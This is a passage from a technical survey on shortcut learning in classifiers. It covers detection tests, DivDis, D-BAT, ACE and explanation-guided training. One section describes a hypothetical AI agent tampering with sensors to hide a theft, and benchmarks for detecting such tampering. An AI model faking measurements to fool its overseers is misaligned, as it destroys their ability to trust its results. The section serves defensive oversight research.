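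Another weakness of concept scores is that the detector for a concept can itself learn a shortcut. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained detectors for 148 everyday objects on the internal activity of an image network. For each object, they then trained a second detector on pictures that the first had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse accepted as "horse". Although trained without pictures of the object, the second detectors recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals. Tests of a bird classifier for the concept "water" should therefore use pictures of lakes without birds, since every training picture of water also contains a waterbird.

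Looking at individual neurons does not avoid the ambiguity. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to every doctor in that data also responds to every man, so no example from the data can show whether the neuron represents doctors or men. To find out, a researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

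### Changing one feature at a time

Editing an input can create the counterexample that the training data lacks. If someone replaces the water behind a duck with forest and the prediction changes to "landbird", the network was using the background. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same logic to text to test models that judge where a recorded run went wrong. The experimenters move one cue and leave the error where it is, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

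An edit can also introduce a new feature, such as a hard outline around a pasted bird. As a control, the experimenter can paste the duck onto a different lake, which should not change the prediction. If the prediction changes about as often as it does with a forest background, the network is probably reacting to the pasting.

Experimenters can only edit features they have thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes how DeGrave and colleagues partly avoided this limit by generating versions of the same X-ray with a different COVID-19 status. The differences between versions showed both medical features and irrelevant ones. Training on data with a perfect shortcut doesn't push a generator to change the medical features and the shortcut independently, so this method produces a list of possible shortcuts that experimenters still have to change separately.

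### Data from another source

Testing a model on data from another source checks for many possible shortcuts at once, including ones nobody has named. Maguolo and Nanni trained networks to separate the COVID-19 repository from two of the other collections, then tested the networks on the third, still with the lungs blacked out. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, and the networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the repository, which doctors around the world had contributed to, had no distinctive look, so the networks learned to recognise the other two collections and treated anything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

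The new data must be independent of the old, which can be hard to ensure. The brain-scan researchers tested their networks on a separately published dataset of 5,941 images, described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. They compared the pixels and found that 71.8% of the images were near-duplicates of images in the original collection, so a network could have scored well on this "external" data mostly by recognising familiar images. On the remaining 1,675 images, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, compared with 94.5% to 95.6% on the original test set.

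A fall in accuracy also does not show its cause, which could be a shortcut, a different mix of patients or inconsistent labels. Outside data are better than edits for detecting a problem but worse for finding its cause.

### Asking a model for suspects

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can suggest features that people might overlook. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 11,225 questions about images that one such model, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly. They asked GPT-4o to identify the errors caused by misleading features and name those features. It proposed 1,717 cases, of which human reviewers accepted 194. For each accepted case, the researchers generated ten images with the suspect feature and ten without it, and tested three models on both sets. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy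 by 30 percentage points or more.

Only about 7% of the original proposals passed testing, so an untested proposal should not count as evidence. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one might do better. A larger obstacle is that the procedure starts from errors, and a perfect shortcut produces none on data from its own source. A developer could instead show a model pictures from both classes and ask for every consistent difference, but these results do not measure how complete such a list would be.

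### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Heatmaps, human reviewers and written lists are all better at finding shortcuts that people can see and name. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, neither the heatmaps nor the concept scores detected the blur. The researchers also tried cutting images into segments automatically, to avoid defining concepts in advance. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

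Changes to the whole image can reveal such signals without anyone having to see them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes an automatic method by Wang and colleagues that treats an image as a sum of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. The method removes one range of patterns at a time and ranks the ranges by how much the network's loss changes. It then tests the network on images that keep only the top-ranked 5% of patterns. Wang and colleagues regard dependence on such a narrow range as a sign of a shortcut, but the intended feature could also lie in a narrow range. For example, fine texture might come from image compression in one dataset and from diseased tissue in another.

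### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

Even a perfect test would show only which features a network uses. Someone would still have to decide which of them are legitimate, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many detection methods rely at least partly on people. The survey also warns that users are often reluctant to check large numbers of examples. They may not need to, because a single judgment that the background should not matter covers all 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds-100%. Such a judgment is harder to make about a faint texture in a scan.

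### A worked example

A developer who suspects a shortcut in Waterbirds-100% could run the tests in this order. The numbers in the fourth step are invented.

1. **Background alone.** Remove each bird, fill the hole with generated scenery and train a new network on the result. Answering "landbird" every time scores 77%, so a held-out score near 100% means that the scenery is enough to predict the label.
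2. **Bird alone.** Put each bird on plain grey and train another network. If it also scores well above 77%, the original network could have learned either feature.
3. **Suspects.** Look at heatmaps for about 50 pictures, and ask a vision-language model how the two classes differ. The list might include water, trees, colour and sharpness.
4. **Edits.** Take 100 held-out waterbirds that the original network classifies correctly. Paste each one onto a forest and, as a control, onto a different lake. Suppose that 62 become "landbird" in the forest and 4 on the new lake. The change of scenery then accounts for about 58 of the 100, give or take 10. For invisible suspects, save all the pictures at one JPEG quality, or blur them all slightly, and count how many predictions change.
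5. **New photographs.** Collect 100 photographs of ducks on grass and 100 of the same species on ponds, and check that none is a copy of a training picture. A large gap in accuracy between the two sets would confirm that the result in step 4 did not come from the pasting.
6. **Judgement.** Decide whether the network was supposed to recognise birds or habitats. If the answer is habitats, the 62 "landbird" predictions in the forest are correct.

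## Benchmarks with all counterexamples removed, and models trained to disagree

Unlabelled data can help when labelled counterexamples are missing. A developer whose training set shows waterbirds only on water may also have thousands of unlabelled photographs from where the classifier will be used, some of which may show ducks on grass. Since 2022, several research groups have used such photographs to train two or more models that all fit the training labels but make different predictions on the unlabelled data. If one model relies on the background, another may have to rely on the bird, and a few labels are then enough to choose between them.

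### The benchmarks

Lee and colleagues built their tests by deleting every counterexample from the training split of existing datasets. They added "CC", for complete correlation, to the datasets' names.

- Waterbirds-CC keeps 4,555 of the original 4,795 training pictures and is almost the same dataset as Waterbirds-100%.
- CelebA-CC uses portraits of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes. It has four versions, each with a different label and shortcut. In one, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the shortcut is lipstick. In another, the label is whether annotators called the person attractive and the shortcut is a smile.
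- MultiNLI-CC consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", which goes with contradictions.
- MNIST-CIFAR is Shah and colleagues' set of handwritten digits stacked on pictures of cars and trucks. The vehicle is the intended feature.

The test sets and the unlabelled data contain the combinations that the training sets lack. For the first three benchmarks, the unlabelled data come from the original validation sets.

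MultiNLI-CC does not quite fit the definition of a perfect shortcut, because a negation word is either present or absent, and a feature with two values cannot determine three labels. A model still has to learn something else to tell "follows" from "neither". Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, merged those two labels, which makes the shortcut perfect. Like Benoit and colleagues, they also use the name CelebA-CC for a different task, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, so CelebA-CC scores from different papers are not comparable.

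The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Lee and colleagues report. DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is their own method.

| Method | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC, open mouth | CelebA-CC, attractive | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 39.8% |
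| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis, which received unlabelled target data and 16 target labels, while the other methods received neither. Just Train Twice and Group DRO also need counterexamples, which these benchmarks lack by design. Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 55.6%, little better than random guessing, so its 47.1% there is not a partial success.

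The 7.0% for ERM looks unusually low. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues on the same benchmark, an ensemble of two ordinary networks reached 34.8%. Benoit and colleagues measured 30.1% for ERM, and the two earlier tests on Waterbirds-100% found 33% and 34%. DivDis's advantage over ordinary training is therefore probably 40 to 50 percentage points, not 75.

DivDis can also perform worse than ERM. In the CelebA-CC version with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ERM and 83.7% for Group DRO.

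When the MNIST-CIFAR training data had no counterexamples, ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. Lee and colleagues then put counterexamples back in stages, and the other methods had caught up with DivDis by the time the training data had the same mix as the target data.

### How DivDis works

DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called heads. The heads share the rest of the network, and each makes its own prediction. Training and selection go as follows:

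1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and adjust every head to predict their labels.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled target pictures and adjust the heads so that their predictions become statistically independent of each other.
3. If necessary, also keep each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, such as the share of each class in the training data. This stops a head from giving every target picture the same label.
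4. After training, get labels for a few target pictures and keep the head that is right most often.

Step 2 minimises the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

*I* = sum over all pairs of answers (*a*, *b*) of *p(a, b)* × log( *p(a, b)* / (*p(a)p(b)*) )

Here *p(a, b)* is the share of target pictures on which the first head predicts *a* and the second predicts *b*, and *p(a)* and *p(b)* are the shares for each head separately. If the heads are independent, *p(a, b)* equals *p(a)p(b)* and the sum is zero.

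Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures, 25 from each of the four groups in Waterbirds. The first head classifies by background. The table shows its answers and those of three possible second heads.

| Group | First head | Copy | Bird head | Contrary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | landbird | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird on water | waterbird | waterbird | landbird | landbird |
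| Waterbird on land | landbird | landbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on water | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Mutual information with first head | | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The copy always gives the same answer as the first head, so two pairs of answers each occur on half of the pictures. Their mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, or 0.69. With the bird head, all four pairs each occur on a quarter of the pictures, so every logarithm is log 1 = 0. The contrary head disagrees with the first head on every picture, but its answers still depend entirely on the background, and its mutual information is as high as the copy's. This is why Lee and colleagues chose independence over outright disagreement.

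The copy and the bird head fit the training labels equally well, so telling them apart requires unlabelled pictures that include birds on the wrong background. If all 100 pictures showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the bird head would always agree with the background head, and their mutual information would be 0.69, the same as for the copy.

When Lee and colleagues trained two heads on points in a plane, both first learned much the same rule as ERM and diverged only after about 100 steps. Each step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary training step, because the network processes two batches.

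Training for disagreement is essential. Lee and colleagues also trained two ordinary networks independently on Waterbirds-CC and used target labels to pick the better one, which reached 36.0% because both had learned to rely on the background.

### How many labels the choice takes

If the target labels come from a random sample, this many are enough to pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

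*m* = 2(log 2*N* − log *δ*)/Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, *δ* = 0.05 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives 2 × (1.39 + 3.00)/0.09, or about 98 labels. Halving Δ quadruples the number of labels. Doubling the number of heads to four, with Δ still at 0.3, raises it only from 98 to 113.

In practice, far fewer labels may be enough than the formula suggests. If one head scores 75% and the other 50%, the formula gives 141 labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that 32 random labels were enough.

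A developer can use even fewer labels by labelling the pictures on which the heads disagree most, which Lee and colleagues call active querying. With two classes, one head must be right and the other wrong on each of these pictures, so every label is evidence for one head over the other. On MNIST-CIFAR a single label was enough. If the better head is right on 90% of the disagreements, a developer who relies on one label will choose the wrong head 10% of the time, but one who goes by the majority of five labels will do so less than 1% of the time. Looking through these pictures can also help a developer find the shortcut, since most would show birds on the wrong background.

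Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which two other methods received between 4 and 128 labelled target pictures. One added these to the ordinary training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an ERM network. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128. Neither of the other methods used the unlabelled pictures, so these helped more than the extra 124 labels. However, retraining can keep improving as labels accumulate, while DivDis uses them only to choose a head, which does not make that head more accurate.

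Heatmaps might replace the labels altogether. On a training picture from MNIST-CIFAR, the two heads gave the same answer, but the heatmap highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. A person who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the head whose heatmap highlighted it. Heatmaps have a poor record with unknown shortcuts, but here the person has two heads to compare, and the features are in separate halves of the picture.

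### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. D-BAT, which stands for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on every unlabelled picture. For two classes, its loss on an unlabelled picture is

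−log( *p₁*(0)*p₂*(1) + *p₁*(1)*p₂*(0) )

where *p₁*(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different answers.

D-BAT was tested on coloured digits, where each digit always had its own colour in training, and on stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. The table gives test accuracy for the better of D-BAT's two models, chosen using labelled validation data in which the shortcut was random.

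| Training data | ERM | D-BAT with unlabelled target data | D-BAT with other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and item of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

In the last column, the unlabelled pictures showed classes that were absent from both the training and the test data. For the vehicle task, they combined zeros and ones with frogs, cats and other things that weren't cars or trucks. For the coloured digits, the models trained on only five of the ten digits, which raised ERM to 27.1%. The unlabelled data therefore need not come from the target, but on the hardest task, using data from elsewhere removed most of the gain.

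Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two equally predictive features, if the first model uses one feature, the second model will learn the other. The proof assumes that the features conflict in every unlabelled example. When the unlabelled data also include waterbirds on water, the loss pushes the second model to classify them as landbirds.

### Each loss assumes a different rate of disagreement

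Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. If every unlabelled picture shows a bird on the wrong background, a bird model and a background model always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then as high as possible, even though they are the pair the developer wants. Lee and colleagues' point about the contrary head is equally good. The two groups assume different kinds of unlabelled data, and each loss suits one kind.

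Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of target data on which the intended feature and the shortcut point to different labels, which equals 1 minus the spurious ratio. They prove that the correct pair of models minimises D-BAT's loss only when the mix rate is 100%. For DivDis, the mix rate has to match the rate expected if the two features were independent, which is 50% when the classes are balanced.

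Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs only a lower limit on the mix rate. Suppose a developer sets the limit to 10% and has 100 unlabelled pictures. ACE finds the 10 on which its two heads are most likely to disagree, trains them to disagree more confidently on those, and does nothing with the other 90. Training amplifies small accidental differences between the heads. The correct pair of heads minimises this loss whenever the true mix rate is at or above the limit, provided both kinds of conflict, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are as common as the method assumes.

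The table shows each loss for a correct pair (one bird model and one background model) with balanced classes. Both models are 99% confident in every answer, because with complete certainty D-BAT's loss would be infinite on any picture where they agree. The ACE columns give the average loss over the pictures ACE selects. The scales differ, so only numbers within a column are comparable. A high number means training pushes the models away from the correct pair.

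| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, limit 10% | ACE, limit 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Benoit and colleagues found that, on MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT was most accurate when every unlabelled picture was a counterexample, and DivDis when half of them were. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion of counterexamples moved away from its optimum. Neither tuning the weight of the disagreement loss nor training more models made up for this drop. As counterexamples disappeared from the unlabelled data, both methods fell to the level of guessing.

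Accuracy fell much less on portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. D-BAT averaged 84.6% when all the unlabelled pictures were counterexamples and 82.8% when half were. A version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence averaged 84.8% and 86.1% in the same two settings. With no counterexamples in the unlabelled data, D-BAT scored 74.6% and the DivDis version 73.2%. The 30-point figure may therefore be close to a worst case, but having some counterexamples improved accuracy in both experiments.

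### How far ACE solves the problem

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with perfect shortcuts, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. The results broadly followed the theory. ACE with a limit of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a limit of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE therefore doesn't need one particular mix rate, but its limit must be no higher than the true rate, and setting it too low loses some accuracy.

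A developer with no labelled target data does not know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of limits and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. The loss gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and the portraits. But the procedure takes many training runs, and they call it somewhat ad hoc. They also knew the true mix rate and the test results when they chose the cut-off for a "noticeable" rise.

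ACE does make other settings easier to tune. Lee and colleagues had found that developers could tune DivDis using only held-out training data, but they tested this on the original Waterbirds, which has counterexamples. Daniels and colleagues found that with perfect shortcuts, DivDis's loss on held-out training data did not correlate with its test error, as expected, since a classifier that relies on the background has no loss on that data. For ACE, the combined loss on held-out training data and unlabelled target data predicted test accuracy almost perfectly.

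They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds training set, with its 240 counterexamples.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy of the other head on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.1% | – |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, limit 10% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, limit 50% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

Several of these figures varied widely between runs, and D-BAT's had a standard deviation of 23 points. The better version of ACE separated birds from backgrounds more cleanly than DivDis, but its lead in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs. Group DRO, which uses background labels, reached about 85% on the same dataset, so a developer who has labelled counterexamples should probably use them directly.

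### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for the better of two models. All pretraining used ImageNet, either with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised).

| Network | ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
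| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

The original D-BAT and DivDis experiments on Waterbirds used the supervised ResNet-50. Replacing it with the second-best network lowered accuracy by 10 points for D-BAT and 21 points for DivDis. With the supervised vision transformer, DivDis did worse than ordinary training. Yet the same transformer worked best for both methods on Office-Home, a collection of household objects. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would do well. Even the best DivDis score on Waterbirds was 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the dataset and turned off DivDis's usual random alterations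 of training pictures, which may explain the difference.

The network matters because two models can disagree in many ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* unlabelled pictures, where *n* is a power of 2, there can be 2*n* − 1 models that fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the pictures, and do no better than chance. With four pictures whose correct labels are 0000, seven such models could predict 0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. Any two of these differ in at least two places, and none has more than two labels right. A loss that only rewards disagreement can't exclude such sets. DivDis and D-BAT work because networks tend to learn simple visual features, and the bird is one of the simplest features left once one model uses the background.

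Which network performs best also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. With one set, a plain feedforward network scored 89.2% and a convolutional network 56.7%. With the other, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%. The researchers had built the two sets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

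Daniels and colleagues do not resolve these criticisms. They used one pretrained image network, a ResNet-50, for all the photographs and one language model for the sentence pairs, so it is unclear whether ACE is less sensitive to the choice of pretrained model. They prove that the correct pair of classifiers minimises ACE's loss, but other pairs may minimise it too.

### More than two models

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two models to find the intended feature. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with the MoCo-v2 network scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. With the supervised ResNet-50, accuracy fell as the number of heads grew towards 64.

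Waterbirds-CC has only two prominent features, so a third model may have nothing useful to learn. Lee and colleagues tested a harder case, with images made of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or other object. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. The table shows the best accuracy any head reached on each picture, where guessing gives 50%.

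| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for that part | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

Four heads did better than two on every part, so extra heads can help when there are more features to find. But no DivDis head learned much about the object, the hardest of the four parts, so choosing among the heads would not help if the object were the intended feature.

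The last row shows the method from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney and colleagues, 2021), which trains many models so that each responds to different changes in the input. Its advantage is that it needs no unlabelled target data, but it did not scale well. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, their 16-model version learned only the digit. On Waterbirds-CC with two models, it reached 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble.

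### Tampered measurements

A perfect shortcut also arises when people judge an AI agent's work by measurements. Suppose sensors show whether a diamond is still in its vault. In the cases people can trust, the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors show it is there" fit the labels equally well. Only the second is still true if an agent tampers with the sensors to hide a theft. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is a set of tests for this problem, in which a detector has to tell real successes from faked ones in data where tampering is possible.

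Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to two of these tests, one about a diamond in a vault and one about generated stories, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. About 10% of the apparent successes in the untrusted data were fake. The developer knows in advance which way the features can disagree, because an agent has no reason to tamper when the diamond is safe. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE's heads to disagree in only that direction. The head that answers "no diamond" when the heads disagree must be the intended one, so it can be chosen without labeling any untrusted cases.

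An existing method still scored highest, with an AUC of 0.985 on the vault test and 0.961 on the stories. It trains a classifier to recognise when the sensors contradict one another, which happens when an agent tampers with some of them but not others. ACE came within 0.01 of this method's AUC on the vault test. On both tests, ACE scored higher than DivDis, and DivDis scored higher than two simple baselines.

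The existing method uses contradictions between sensors, which are partial counterexamples that ACE ignores. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave such contradictions. That is plausible, but they did not test it against such an agent. ACE would also still need examples of tampering in its unlabelled data, because if the agent had not yet tampered with anything, the sensor readings would always correctly show whether the diamond was there.

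### Where the unlabelled data come from

Most of these experiments use unlabelled data that researchers arranged to contain many counterexamples, such as the balanced Waterbirds validation set. Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on chest X-rays, where drains are a soft shortcut for a collapsed lung. They chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required already knowing about the shortcut. Even in this fairly favourable set-up, the AUC for patients without a drain rose only slightly, from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737.

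New data usually differ from the training data in other ways too, which gives the models an easier way to disagree. Suppose the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera. A second model could predict the label the background suggests in pictures from the old camera, and the opposite label in pictures from the new one. It would fit every training label and fully satisfy D-BAT's loss without learning anything about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method, and say that large networks, which learn such solutions more easily, need a smaller weight on the disagreement loss. They used weights from 1 down to one millionth. Daniels and colleagues report the same weakness in ACE and suggest also training the network to represent old and new data similarly.

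If no suitable pictures exist, a developer might generate them. Pagliardini and colleagues tried shifting training examples slightly in the direction that made the two models disagree most. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because changes too small to notice can flip a deep network's answer.

*Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Scimeca et al., 2023) proposes using diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, to make images for models to disagree on. It reports that diffusion models, at certain stages of training, can produce new combinations of features even if those features always occur together in their training images. Models trained to disagree on the generated images relied less on the main shortcut. The new combinations come from the generator's inductive bias, since the training images don't show which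 features can occur separately. A developer can at least check the generated images for new combinations, such as ducks in forests. Generated images can also carry traces of their generator, which would give a second model an easy way to disagree, just as images from a new camera would.

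## Supervision that shows which part of the input matters

Unlabelled pictures can separate the bird from the background only if some of them show birds outside their usual surroundings. A designer without such pictures can instead mark which pixels in the training pictures show the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a bird classifier normally gets no information about what defines each type of bird. The marks supply some of that information and, although they add no counterexamples, they constrain how the network reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

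### Why marks can break the tie

In the two-weight model, the score is *w_b b* + *w_s s*. Bird and background always agree in training, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Suppose the designer marks *s*, the background, as irrelevant and penalises how fast the score changes when *s* changes. That rate is *w_s*, so training now minimises

loss(*w_b* + *w_s*) + *λw_s*²

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) still have the same loss, but their penalties are 0, *λ* and 4*λ*. Moving weight from the background to the bird lowers the penalty and leaves the loss unchanged. The best solution therefore has *w_s* = 0, and the model classifies every waterbird on land correctly.

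This is consistent with the proof that no procedure can beat a coin flip under both intentions. The proof assumes that the procedure receives the same information whichever feature the designers want. Here the information differs, because designers who wanted the background would have marked *b* instead. In effect, the penalty trains the model to keep its score the same when the scenery behind a duck changes slightly, without anyone having to collect or label those pictures, which are outside the training set.

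### Penalties on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea into a training method for neural networks. A person supplies a mask *A*, in which *A_nd* is 1 if input value *d* (one pixel, say) should not matter in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The network minimises the sum of three terms:

- label loss: sum over *n* and *k* of −*y_nk* log *p_nk*
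- explanation penalty: *λ₁* × sum over *n* and *d* of (*A_nd* × ∂/∂*x_nd* [sum over *k* of log *p_nk*])²
- weight penalty: *λ₂* × sum of the squared weights

Here *p_nk* is the probability the network gives to class *k* for example *n*, and *y_nk* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative in the second term, called the input gradient, measures how much the output would change if pixel *x_nd* changed slightly.

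Ross and colleagues found that penalizing the slope of log probabilities worked best in practice, and a short calculation suggests why. When a two-class network is confident, with a margin of 5, the slope of its probabilities is only 0.7% of the margin's slope. A penalty on the slope of the probabilities would therefore have little effect on a network that relied confidently on the background. The slope of the summed log probabilities is 99% of the margin's slope.

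Their main test used the Decoy MNIST digits. In training, each image has a small grey square in the corner whose shade is 255 minus 25 times the digit. In the test set, the shades are random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training set but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% when trained and tested on plain digits. When every training image came with a mask marking the square, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits.

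A perfect shortcut makes it hard to choose the penalty weight *λ₁*, because a model that relies on the shortcut also scores well on a validation set from the same source. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ₁* until the label loss and the explanation penalty are about equally large. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with much larger values the penalty outweighed the label loss and the network did no better than random guessing.

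They also measured how many masks a network needs. They made images, five pixels by five, that two rules classified equally well: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without masks, networks always learned the corner rule. Making them learn the other rule took corner masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

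If nobody knows what to mask, the method can generate its own masks. It trains one network, masks the pixels with the largest input gradients, then trains a second network, which has to use something else. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy for plain digits. Unlike the methods that train models to disagree, this one needs no unlabelled data, but a person still has to decide which network uses the right feature.

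### Explanatory interactive learning

In explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, a person supplies the masks in response to the model's own explanations:

1. The network trains on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. A person looks at some of its predictions, each with an explanation of what the network used.
3. The person marks whatever should not have mattered.
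4. The network trains further, either with a penalty on the marked parts or on copies of the examples in which those parts have random content. Then the cycle repeats.

*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version of this that uses feedback on only 189 of 54,000 training digits, after one ordinary pass through the data. Most earlier work, according to the paper, had used feedback on every example. The paper also reports that the original accuracy is harder to recover when the decoy has no exceptions.

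The user can correct only what the explanation shows, and explanation maps often miss shortcuts that the user does not already suspect. The interactive version is therefore weakest against unsuspected shortcuts, where a designer most needs help.

### A text description as the mask

Drawing masks for 4,795 pictures would be tedious, so Petryk and colleagues generate them from text. Their method, GALS (Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification), uses CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images on the web. They give CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and use an explanation method to map the parts of each training picture that match. The maps are coarse, at seven cells by seven, so they enlarge each one to the size of the picture. They also scale its values to between 0 and 1.

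The classifier is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its penalty is a softer version of the one by Ross and colleagues:

*λ* × average over pictures of |input gradient × (1 − map value)|

On Waterbirds-100%, GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.7%, averaged over ten runs. A network that learned its own attention map without text guidance reached 41.6%, so the phrases account for much of the gain. On the version with 5% counterexamples, GALS improved on ordinary training by only 3.5 points. It makes sense that the guidance matters most when the labels don't determine which feature to learn.

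CLIP was more useful for locating the birds than for classifying them. When it classified them directly, by comparing each picture with the names of the two classes, its worst-group accuracy was 43.5%. When Petryk and colleagues instead trained a classifier on CLIP's features with the Waterbirds-100% labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 32.2%.

### Boxes on one picture in a hundred

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used rectangles around the birds, which are much cheaper to draw than exact outlines. They used boxes for a random 1% of the training pictures, or about 48. Their preferred penalty, the Energy loss, is

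−(positive map values inside the box) / (all positive map values)

where the map is an explanation of the network's own prediction. The loss is lowest when the whole explanation lies inside the box. It doesn't matter where in the box it lies, so the network can ignore the scenery in the corners. In tests on ordinary photographs, this loss worked almost as well with boxes up to 50% too large.

The reported gains on Waterbirds-100% need careful interpretation because Rao and colleagues always treat waterbirds on land as the worst group, although landbirds on water often did worse. Their headline result comes from a B-cos network, a type designed so that its explanations match its computations. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, but its accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%.

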